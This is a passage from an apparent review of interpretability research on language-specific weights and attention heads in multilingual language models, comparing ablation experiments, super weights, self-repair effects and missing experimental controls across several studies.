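|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.99 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Persian, 1.90 |
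| Spanish | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Italian, 0.60 |
| Russian | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Ukrainian, 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Japanese, 0.17 |
| Korean | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.06 | Japanese, 0.32 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1.56 | Persian, 0.11 |

Deleting a language's set raises the loss on that language more than on any other, and more than deleting any other set does. Among the six languages used for selection, five of the six diagonal entries are near 1 nat or above, and no off-diagonal entry exceeds 0.13. The exception is Chinese, where deleting its own set raised the loss by only 0.34 nats, less than three times the increase the same deletion caused on Arabic.

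The last column shows which other languages the damage spread to. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to similar letters or sentence structure. These two explanations are hard to separate for Russian and Ukrainian, which share an alphabet and a language family. Persian is easier to interpret because it is an Indo-European language, unrelated to Arabic, but is written in a version of the Arabic script. Deleting the Arabic set raised the loss on Persian by 1.90 nats.

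The tables for single languages compare each high-scoring set only with a low-scoring one, which is an easy test to pass, and include no random set of equal size. The experiments on the shared region offer a rough substitute because they include deleting a random 1% of the same model's weights. The subtraction leaves each language with at most 1% of the weights, so the random set is at least as large as the Russian one.

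| Language | Russian set deleted | Random 1% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 1.23 | 0.0004 |
| Ukrainian | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Italian | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Portuguese | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Spanish | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The 0.0004 figure for Russian may be a misprint or an accident, because random deletion raised the loss by about 0.02 nats or more in every other language. Even if the true value were 0.05, deleting the Russian set would do about 25 times as much damage to Russian as deleting a random set. Deleting the Russian set damaged Spanish and Japanese no more than deleting random weights did. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the set is selective, although Zhang and colleagues do not make the comparison.

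When they selected the Russian weights with 10,000 samples instead of 100,000, the result was similar but weaker. Deleting those weights raised the loss by 0.87 nats on Russian and 0.66 on Ukrainian. They did not check how many weights the two sets shared, so the sets could be quite different.

The eleven languages do not include English. The main evidence about English comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 42.5% to 39.3% without the Arabic set and to 39.7% without the Vietnamese set.

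### The Arabic exam

Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on ArabicMMLU, a similar exam in Arabic, after removing the questions whose correct answer was A. Deleting the Arabic set cut accuracy on the remaining questions from 25.6% to 1.5%, while deleting the Vietnamese set raised it slightly to 26.7%.

Much of this apparent, almost total loss of Arabic probably comes from a change in how the model answers. After the deletion, the average probability it gave to option A rose from 0.36 to 0.64. A model that always chose A would score zero on the remaining questions even if it understood them all. The intact model scored 25.6%, close to the 20% to 25% expected from a model that knew no Arabic and guessed evenly, so these questions could detect little loss of Arabic.

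The perplexity results do not have this problem, and neither does a small demonstration in which the model had to continue the sentence "There are 365 days in a year and 12". Without the Arabic set, the model completed the sentence correctly in English and Chinese but produced nonsense in Arabic. A researcher could measure the loss on exam questions by moving the correct answer between positions and averaging the results.

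### Freezing the shared region during further training

If all languages need the shared region, protecting it should reduce forgetting. Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model on 100,000 Arabic sentences, once updating every weight and once with the top 5% frozen.

| Perplexity after training on Arabic | All weights trained | Top 5% frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.566 | 3.557 |
| English | 20.56 | 18.80 |
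| Chinese | 563.4 | 90.8 |

Freezing did not worsen results in Arabic. It lowered the loss on Chinese by 1.83 nats but on English by only 0.09. At a tenth of the learning rate, training with and without freezing gave nearly the same results, so freezing helped only when the learning rate was high enough to do serious harm. Even with the region frozen, Chinese perplexity was 91, a severe decline for a model that began below 10 on the Chinese test texts.

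The experiment did not include a run with a random 5% of the weights frozen. Freezing high-scoring weights is probably better than freezing random ones, but the result does not show by how much. Zhang and colleagues add that outright freezing suits small datasets better than large ones, and propose limiting how far the weights can move instead.

### Attention heads in three models

Liu and colleagues looked for language-specific attention heads in Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They computed their gate score, LAHIS, on Wikipedia text, selected the top 2% of heads for each language (about 14 to 20), and removed the general heads that all the languages share.

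They deleted each set of heads and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen heads. The average increases in loss on the target language, converted from their perplexities, are as follows.

| Model | Languages | Random heads | Language's own heads | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 10 | 0.02 | 0.31 | English, 0.16 | Chinese, 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 | English, 0.18 | Indonesian, 0.78 |
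| Mistral-7B | 7 | 0.01 | 0.37 | English, 0.12 | Thai, 0.57 |

Deleting the selected heads did more harm than deleting random ones in all 27 cases. English was the least affected language in all three models. This may be because a model trained on so much English has more heads that can perform the same function, but the deletions do not test this.

High-scoring heads were mostly in the lower layers, so the random heads differed from them in position as well as in score. Deleting a head from an early layer affects every later layer. Deleting random heads from the same layers would show how much of the damage comes from position alone.

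To test specificity, Liu and colleagues deleted each language's heads in turn and measured perplexity on all the languages. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when its own heads were deleted. This comparison does not show whether deleting a language's heads hurt that language more than it hurt the others.

The general heads made up about 1% of the heads in Aya and 5% in Llama. Deleting them lowered average summary quality from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, while deleting random heads changed it by less than one point. Some languages depended on the general heads more than others. In Aya, Hindi scores fell only from 85.7 to 84.0, while Indonesian scores fell from 68.3 to 47.9.

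Other experiments used the heads to change a model's output. Mistral-7B often summarised foreign-language articles in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. Deleting 5% of the heads, chosen for their scores on English, raised this to 100%. For Spanish, the share rose from 67% to 100%. The results were compared only with those of the intact model, so they don't show whether deleting other important heads would also have made English summaries less common.

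In a third test, the prompt described a person's job in two languages, with conflicting statements, and then asked a question in English. The model's preference for one language's answer rose by about ten percentage points when that language's heads were strengthened or the other language's heads were deleted. This shift suggests that the heads influence which text the model draws on but are far from controlling it.

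Liu and colleagues also trained only the gates on a language's top heads, using 200 reading questions. Aya's average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 61.1%, compared with 56.2% when they trained the gates on random heads. The top heads included the general heads, so the gain shows that adjusting high-scoring heads helps, but not that adjusting language-specific heads does.

### Deletions compared with brain recordings

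In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) connected the method of summing scores during further training to neuroscience. They used two sizes each of LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In each model, they selected one set of weights shared across languages and separate sets for English, Chinese and French. Each set contains 1% of the weights in every layer and component they covered. The sets are therefore equal in size and similarly spread through the model, which removes one problem with comparing the sets in LLaMA-2.

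The brain data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language for about 100 minutes in a scanner. Of these, 49 listened in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. Cui and colleagues ran the story's text through a model and took the numbers its last layer produced for each word. They fitted a linear formula that predicts activity at each point in the brain from those numbers, then measured the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on a part of the recording they had held back. They then deleted a set of the model's weights and repeated the procedure.

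Deleting the shared set reduced the average correlation across the brain by 60.32%. Deleting random weights, as a control, did less harm. But deleting the shared set also destroyed the models' ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English Wikipedia articles rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged would be expected to match the brain less well under almost any account of how the two are related. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest deleting different amounts, and comparing sets that do equal damage to the model's language ability.

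The language-specific deletions had smaller effects, which depended on the listeners' language. In the example shown, a Mistral model with 8 billion weights, deleting the French set reduced the predictions for French listeners more than the other language-specific deletions did, and the same was true for English and Chinese. The English and French sets each affected the other language's listeners more than Chinese listeners. Similarly, in LLaMA-2, damage spread mainly to languages with a similar script or origin.

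Each comparison uses the same listeners and the same recording before and after the deletion, so differences between translations or scanners cannot create the effect directly. However, the random control applies only to the shared set, not to the language-specific ones. The paper also describes the loss of language ability after the language-specific deletions as selective but does not give perplexities for each language, which would have made the results comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

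The text used for selection is another weakness. The English sample was *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, the French was *L'Étranger* and *Les Misérables*, and the Chinese was two classical novels and a translation of Jules Verne. A weight that scores highly only on the English sample could matter for English in general or only for nineteenth-century English fiction. The brain recordings reduce this worry somewhat because they used a different book.

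### Score vectors across subjects and formats

*Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, AAAI 2025) compares the scores directly instead of selecting sets of weights. It computes a first-order score for every weight on a single input, using the logit of the model's most likely token in place of the loss, and treats the scores as one long vector. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is 1 if the scores have the same proportions and 0 if no weight has a nonzero score on both inputs.

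In the smaller LLaMA-2, inputs from different datasets had fairly similar vectors in the first 12 layers and less similar ones after that. Larger and newer models showed the same tendency. The table gives average similarities in layers 20 to 30 for four English datasets and one code dataset. HellaSwag and SIQA test common sense, and C4 is ordinary web text.

| | MMLU | HellaSwag | SIQA | Code | C4 |
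|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| HellaSwag | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| SIQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Code | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| C4 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Wang, Dai and colleagues interpret this as a division between general weights in the early layers and task-specific weights in the later ones. The contrast between exam questions and code supports this interpretation, but the comparison of C4 with itself complicates it. Two pieces of web text from C4 have a similarity of 0.14, which is lower than the similarity between an exam question and a piece of code. Web pages vary widely in subject, so a low similarity between two inputs need not mean that they belong to different categories.

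Some of the high values probably arise because MMLU, HellaSwag and SIQA all consist of multiple-choice questions. The score concerns only the next token, so if that token is an answer letter, the vectors partly reflect the weights that produce answer letters. Wang, Dai and colleagues suggest this as a reason for a slight rise in similarity in the last layers.

To test deletion, they pruned half the weights with a modified version of Wanda, using either MMLU or SIQA as calibration text. Calibrating on MMLU rather than SIQA gave higher accuracy on MMLU, by 0.4 points in the smaller LLaMA-2, 4.7 in the larger one and 5.5 in Llama-3-8B. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 256 questions, in which case the 0.4-point gap is one question. On SIQA, calibrating on SIQA helped one model, hurt another and made no difference to the third. These experiments are indirect evidence, because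 none of them involved deleting the weights that scored highest on one dataset and measuring the effect on another.

### Speech and text

Wang and colleagues trained speech models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights to answer spoken questions, and calculated scores on a thirtieth of the training data. They paired each recording with its transcript. Because both inputs had the same content, the comparison is cleaner than one between novels in different languages.

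| Model and input | Intact | Top 3% deleted | Bottom 3% deleted | Random 3% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, speech | 2.08 | 114,000 | 2.18 | 3.85 |
| 1 billion, text | 3.65 | 268,000 | 3.81 | 6.39 |
| 8 billion, speech | 1.75 | 272,000 | 1.76 | 3.54 |
| 8 billion, text | 3.12 | 260,000 | 3.19 | 5.47 |

The perplexities show that the highest-scoring weights are essential for both speech and text input. Wang and colleagues did not select and delete a set of weights for speech alone or text alone, so these results don't show whether either form of input has weights of its own.

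They instead used the scores to track how written ability changed as the models learned speech. In the smaller model, the highest scores on text moved from the later middle layers to much earlier ones. In the larger model, the pattern across layers stayed similar but the scores fell everywhere. They regard this shift as the main cause of the decline in written ability. The lower scores could have a simpler explanation, because the models learned to give the same answers to spoken questions. If this also lowered their loss on those answers in text, the gradients would shrink too.

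Slowing the training of high-scoring layers preserved some written ability, but it also lowered the average learning rate, because the method multiplied each layer's rate by a factor between 0.6 and 1. A comparison with a uniform reduction of the same average size would show whether the choice of layers mattered. LoRA, which does not use the scores, gave the larger model its best results on spoken questions, raising accuracy on one set from 38.7% to 42.9%. It also preserved more written ability than ordinary training.

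Wang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring weights cluster in particular rows and columns of each matrix, as did Zhang and colleagues and Gu and Feng. They take this as a sign that the model encodes language ability in a few directions. Some clustering follows from the formula alone. If a matrix W multiplies an input x, and δ is the gradient with respect to its output, the score of one weight on one token is

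$$|g_{ij}\,W_{ij}| = |\delta_i|\,|x_j|\,|W_{ij}|.$$

A large input value raises the scores in a whole column, and a large output gradient raises the scores in a whole row, so stripes would appear even if the weights had no special arrangement.

### Points of agreement and missing controls

In every study that compared the two, deleting high-scoring weights or heads did far more damage than deleting an equal number of random ones. Evidence across the studies also shows that related languages share much of what the score selects. For example, Spanish and Portuguese had similar scores, and deleting what was selected for Russian also damaged Ukrainian. Deleting shared sets did more harm than deleting the sets for single languages. The selection rules made this result likely from the start for LLaMA-2 and for attention heads, because they exclude the most widely important parts from each language's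 own set.

The studies agree less about where the language-specific parts are. Xie and colleagues found that language pairs shared nearly all attention neurons and differed mainly in the higher feed-forward layers. Zhu and colleagues likewise found the highest scores for language-specific neurons in BLOOM's last layers. Liu and colleagues found language-specific heads mostly in the lower layers. The studies scored different units in different models and normalised the scores differently, so the results may not conflict, but together they do not yet show where language-specific parts are in general.

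The controls vary even more than the methods.

| What the researchers selected | Deletion test across categories | Random set deleted | Most useful missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in translation models | Only after training had separated them | No | Deletion in the original model |
| Neurons in BLOOM | No | No | Deletion of each language's neurons |
| Shared region in LLaMA-2 | Yes | Yes | Random weights in the retraining and freezing experiments |
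| Sets for six languages in LLaMA-2 | Yes | Not for these sets | Random set of equal size |
| Attention heads | Yes | Yes | Random heads from the same layers |
| Shared set in the brain study | Yes | Yes | Another set that does equal damage to the model |
| Language sets in the brain study | Yes | No | Perplexity in each language after each deletion |
| Score vectors for different datasets | No | No | Deletion of the weights that score highly on one dataset |
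| Weights in speech models | On speech and text | Yes | Separate sets for speech and text |

For the language sets in LLaMA-2 and in the brain study, there is also no measure of how much the sets from two samples of the same language would overlap, so a reader cannot tell how many of the weights in a "Russian" set would still be there if the researchers had chosen different Russian books.

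## What the damage from deleting a set of weights shows

Deleting the highest-scoring 1% of LLaMA-2's weights destroys its ability to predict text in 30 languages, and Zhang and colleagues infer that those weights encode linguistic competence. This inference, the argument's second premise, fails if the deletion breaks something the whole network relies on, or if a few of the deleted weights cause nearly all the damage.

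### Zero as an unnatural value

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to setting parts of a network to zero. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so zeroing them can put later layers into states that never occurred in training. If performance then falls, the experimenter cannot tell whether the network needed the deleted part or whether the zeros disrupted the later layers. Hanna and colleagues apply this objection to the shared region in LLaMA-2. They add that Zhang and colleagues never checked whether the deletion harms language in particular, so the region might serve the model's abilities in general.

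Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do harm. What they call deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts false information. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually 5 and falls to 0 only at the start of a quotation. Setting it to 0 everywhere removes the information about quotations and also makes later layers treat every token as the start of one.

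To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss on } x \text{ with the activation set to } a\big].$$

Replacing an activation with any constant removes all the information it carried about the input, so if zero does more harm than a\*, the excess must come from spoofing. The same is true if the average activation, or a value from an unrelated input, does more harm than a\*.

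They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model should complete with the right one of two names. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the average activation. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. A more careful method replaces each activation with the one from the same sentence with different names, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from zeroing and 0.907 with the ranking from the best constant.

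GPT-2 may be an extreme case of how much the replacement value for deleted units matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) deleted the top 1% of units for various grammatical rules in seven models, once by setting them to zero and once by setting them to an average activation. In five of the models, the two methods lowered accuracy in almost the same pattern, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models were within about 0.0001 of zero, while those in GPT-2 were often far from zero. But each average was taken over all units, so it may not have been a normal value for any particular unit.

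*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that damage can remain selective when the deletion method changes. The study deleted the top 0.1% of neurons for each of several domains in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Replacing the language neurons' activations with values from contrasting inputs lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on the others. In every domain, deleting the domain's own neurons did more harm than deleting another domain's, whether the activations were replaced with contrasting values, averages or zeros.

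Zeroing can also have too little effect. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found that setting language-specific neurons to zero barely raised perplexity, and argued that zeroing a neuron does not necessarily switch it off.

### Replacing a weight with something other than zero

An activation varies across inputs, so an experimenter can replace it with its average or its value on another input. A weight has the same value on every input, so either replacement would leave it unchanged. Li and Janson's method, which searches for the constant with the lowest loss, does not carry over to weights either, because a trained weight is already a constant that training adjusted to lower the loss. Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no technique for weights comparable to swapping activations between inputs.

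Instead of setting deleted weights to zero, researchers can replace them with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods by measuring how far the damaged model's predictions moved from the original's. With the matrix average, the typical result differed from zeroing by only about 2%, because that average is very close to zero. The difference was about 17% with the average of a single row and about 55% with the average of a single column.

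Zero is therefore an ordinary value for a weight. What can become abnormal is the sum that the weight contributes to. If weights w₁, w₂ and so on multiply inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, deleting a set S removes all of its products from the sum. An experimenter could put back their average:

$$\sum_{j \notin S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \in S} w_j \bar{x}_j,$$

where x̄ⱼ is the average input over a body of text. This removes only the part of each product that varies with the input, which makes it the closest equivalent to using an average activation. Zhang and colleagues did not try it, so their results do not show how much of the damage came from losing a constant that the rest of the network expected.

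*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a way to swap the weights themselves between two models of the same architecture, one of which has an ability that the other lacks or has only weakly. The experimenter copies selected weights from one model into the other and measures how much of the ability moves with them. To study Russian, one could train a copy of a model on Russian text and then return the copy's high-scoring weights to their values from before that training. This would show how much the changes to those weights improved the model's Russian, but not what its original Russian depended on.

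### How a few weights can ruin a model

Some networks have a few weights that produce enormous activations. Each layer adds its output to the token's list of numbers, so a very large number stays there for later layers. Each layer divides the list by its root mean square before using it, and the large number affects that divisor.

Suppose a list has 4,096 numbers, of which one is 1,000 and the rest have size 1. The root mean square is 15.7, so dividing by it reduces the ordinary numbers to size 0.064. Deleting the weight that produced the 1,000 lowers the root mean square to about 1, which makes every ordinary number entering the next layer almost 16 times as large. The layer then receives inputs on a scale that never occurred in training, whatever the language of the text.

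Zhang and colleagues found an example in the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2, where each normalisation step multiplies every position in the activation vector by its own trained weight. When they reset one of these weights in an early layer to 1, its value before training, perplexity on Chinese rose from 5.9 to 83,224. Multiplying the weight by 10 instead raised perplexity to 4,363. The same changes to the weights for two other positions had no noticeable effect. The model works only if this weight stays near its trained value, so setting it to zero is just one of the changes that would ruin the model's performance.

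Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, had already found similar weights in older transformers, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. In each layer's final normalisation step they deleted the weights for a few positions with unusually large values. As a control, they deleted the same number of weights at random positions and averaged over 1,000 draws. These are the losses in nats:

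| Model | Weights deleted | Intact | Random positions | Outlier positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Training after the deletion largely repaired the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues found that deleting BERT-base's two outlier positions lowered its scores on language-understanding tests by 8.6 to 44.1 points if the model had already been trained on those tests, but by only 0.7 to 2.9 points if it was trained on them afterwards. So most of what the model needed for these tests was still there or easy to relearn. LLaMA-2's quick recovery after a little training on Chinese fits the same explanation.

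Deleting outlier weights can lower some test scores much more than others. Deleting the weights at one of BERT's two outlier positions lowered its score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity and by 2.2 points on a test of grammar. Deleting those at the other position lowered the similarity score by 4.4 points and the grammar score by 22.2. An experimenter who ran only these two tests might have concluded that BERT had separate weights for meaning and grammar.

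### Super weights

Yu and colleagues later traced large activations in language models to single entries of the second feed-forward matrix and called these entries super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked whether the same entries matter on different texts. They ran 1,000 passages through the 1-billion-weight OLMo model, and nine weights were among those producing the largest activations on every passage. They then zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues published for five models. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing gives about 25%.

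| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet the model still answered most of the questions correctly. A large rise in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge or skills behind its predictions.

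In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing two weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose the weights by size rather than by the activations they produced, and size is a poor guide. Deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect, even though they are larger than those in OLMo-1B. The result shows that deleting a very large weight can be harmless, but these five models may still have super weights elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B probably does, since it closely resembles Llama-3-8B.

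In the same study, training only 100 candidate super weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 60.7% to 25.3%, and training 4,096 of them lowered it to 26.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although this was tested with only one random draw. The weights whose deletion does the most damage may therefore be a poor choice for teaching a model something new.

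### Deleting one weight in two million

The first-order score can also identify critical weights. In masking experiments by Datta and colleagues, zeroing about 1,500 extreme-scoring weights, or one in two million, reduced the performance of a 3-billion-weight LLaMA to near zero on most tests. Two other models, with 4 and 12 billion weights, showed similar drops.

The damaged models failed in several ways. In one math problem from the tests, the model must work out how much each child gets if Greg and his three younger siblings share $20. One version of Qwen3 with 8,000 of its 4 billion weights deleted repeated the word "Greg" endlessly. Another gave a fluent answer but divided the money by three instead of four. Versions that had lost 8,000 weights chosen by size or gradient alone solved the problem.

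This seriously weakens conclusions drawn from deleting larger sets. If the smallest LLaMA-2 is as fragile as the 3-billion-weight model, deleting about 3,400 weights would ruin it, or about one in 20,000 of the weights in its top 1%. The collapse would then be no evidence of what the rest of the set does.

Super weights may not explain these failures. The nine consistent super weights in OLMo-1B were in the first 12 of its 16 layers, whereas most of the extreme-scoring weights that Datta and colleagues deleted were in the last layers. A change of scale there can affect only the few layers that follow, so deleting those weights probably causes damage in some other way.

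### Sparing the outlier dimensions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether outliers alone could explain the collapse of LLaMA-2. They deleted whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, which they call dimensions, starting with those that contained the most high-scoring weights. They then repeated the test but kept the two dimensions they had identified as outliers. The table gives the rise in loss for the 7-billion-weight model, converted from perplexities. The intact model's perplexity was about 6.45.

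| Matrices | Dimensions deleted | Outliers included | Outliers spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward | 1 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 3 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 10 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Feed-forward only | 1 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Feed-forward only | 3 | 9.4 | 0.17 |
| Feed-forward only | 10 | 10.5 | 0.96 |
| Attention only, within heads | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
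| Attention only, within heads | 10 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Sparing the outliers made a large difference when only one dimension was deleted, but almost none once three were. Deleting ten random dimensions raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, so the other high-scoring dimensions clearly matter. In the feed-forward matrices, though, sparing the outliers reduced the damage from deleting ten dimensions by about nine-tenths, while within attention heads it made no difference.

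This is a good answer to the claim that two dimensions explain everything, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered. The test protected two dimensions, and the results of Datta and colleagues suggest that a model can have critical weights outside them. It also deleted complete rows and columns, whereas the top 1% consists of weights scattered over every matrix. A closer test would delete the top 1% except for its few thousand highest-scoring weights and, separately, delete only those few thousand. Even if many dimensions are critical, they may be needed to keep the network stable and have no particular connection with language.

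The sets for single languages are less prone to this problem. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the other languages' top weights from each set, partly to exclude such critical dimensions, so any outlier that scores highly on two or more of the six languages drops out. This probably helps explain why deleting the Russian set raised the loss on Russian text by about 1 nat instead of 10 or more.

### Weights that back each other up

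The first-order estimate for a set of weights is the sum of the estimates for its members, but the actual effects of deleting them do not add up. Weight A has a gate a, and weight B has a gate b. Each gate equals 1 in the intact network and 0 after its weight is deleted. The table compares two invented loss functions.

| Loss added | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both | Sum of first-order estimates |
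|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5(1 − a)(1 − b) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5(1 − ab) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first row, either weight can do the job, so deleting one does no damage and deleting both does damage of 5. The derivative with respect to each gate is zero. A search by first-order score would miss both weights, and so would a search that deleted weights one at a time. In the second row, the job needs both weights, and adding their separate effects counts the same damage twice.

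The second-order estimate for a set includes an interaction term for every pair of weights. The top 1% of weights in the smallest LLaMA-2 model contains about 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so the interactions can add up to a large total even if each one is negligible.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for example, deleting three dimensions within the attention heads raised the loss by 1.4 nats with the outliers left in place, and deleting three from the feed-forward matrices raised it by 0.17. Deleting from both kinds of matrix together raised it by 9.1. The comparison is rough because the feed-forward test covered more matrices than the joint test, but that should have made the gap between the joint and separate results smaller.

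*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a clearer example of the same pattern, found by deleting every combination of four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models. Deleting any one, two or three did mild damage, while deleting all four raised perplexity by as much as five to six orders of magnitude. Testing only combinations of up to three would have made these neurons seem unimportant.

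### Self-repair

Other parts of a network can also compensate for a deletion and hide its effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer increases another layer's contribution to the answer, which partly makes up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for single attention heads across ordinary training text, though it was imperfect and noisy.

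Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how other heads compensate for deleted ones in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name. In the intact model, that name's logit exceeds the other's by 2.57, and deleting the three heads lowered this margin only to 2.29. Eight other heads compensated, with their combined contribution rising from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues deleted the three heads but held the other eight at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so changes in the eight heads' outputs were compensating for the deletion.

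They prove that no score computed on the intact model can always find such backups. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when deleted. Their own method therefore measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after deleting a chosen set S, and ranks heads by the increase:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of deleting } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of deleting } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}.$$

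With their method, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best gradient-based score on the intact model managed 67%, and chance would give 50%. The change in a gradient-based score from before the deletion to after it did almost as well as their method, also at about 94%. The gradient was therefore adequate for finding backups once they had removed the main heads. This suggests a simple extension for language studies, which is to delete the Russian set, recompute the Russian scores, and look for weights whose scores have risen.

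The method is less convincing beyond this example. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of this picture, arguing that some apparent self-repair comes from components that already oppose the deleted one in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the correct name, and a later head subtracts a third of that contribution, leaving 2. Deleting the first head also removes the later head's subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no backup head has become active. On the task with names, all seven heads that fitted the paper's account already opposed the deleted component in this way.

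Under either explanation, a small loss after deletion does not show that a component did little in the intact model. A large loss after deleting a whole set is more informative, because the deletion also removes any backups inside the set. But there is no unique way to divide that loss among the set's members.

### Necessary and sufficient

Deleting a set of weights can show at most that a model needs them. Hanna and colleagues point out that an experimenter can destroy an ability without finding all the parts that produce it, because removing one indispensable part is enough.

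The complementary test keeps the set and disables the rest. Research on circuits does this routinely. A circuit is a small part of a network, usually a set of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks, that should be able to perform a task alone. Hanna and colleagues run the model on a sentence such as one beginning "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb. For every connection outside the circuit, they substitute activations from a run on "The key on the cabinet". If m is the intact model's performance, m_C the performance with only the circuit working normally, and m_∅ the performance with every connection replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

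$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}.$$

If the intact model scores 0.8, the fully replaced one −0.6 and the circuit 0.6, then F is 1.2 / 1.4, or 0.86.

One study searched for circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. In each case, the researchers set a threshold of 85% and took the smallest circuit that reached it, so their finding is the size of the circuit. On average, a circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of the network's connections, and one for remembering the colours of objects contained 3.00%.

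They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for grammar and word meaning did better on one another's tasks than on tasks that required facts or reasoning, yet they shared few connections. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median overlap was 0.15 between two circuits of this kind and 0.11 between one of them and a circuit for facts or reasoning. Two circuits can therefore do similar work even if they share few connections, and neither comparing top-scoring weights nor deleting a set of weights would show this.

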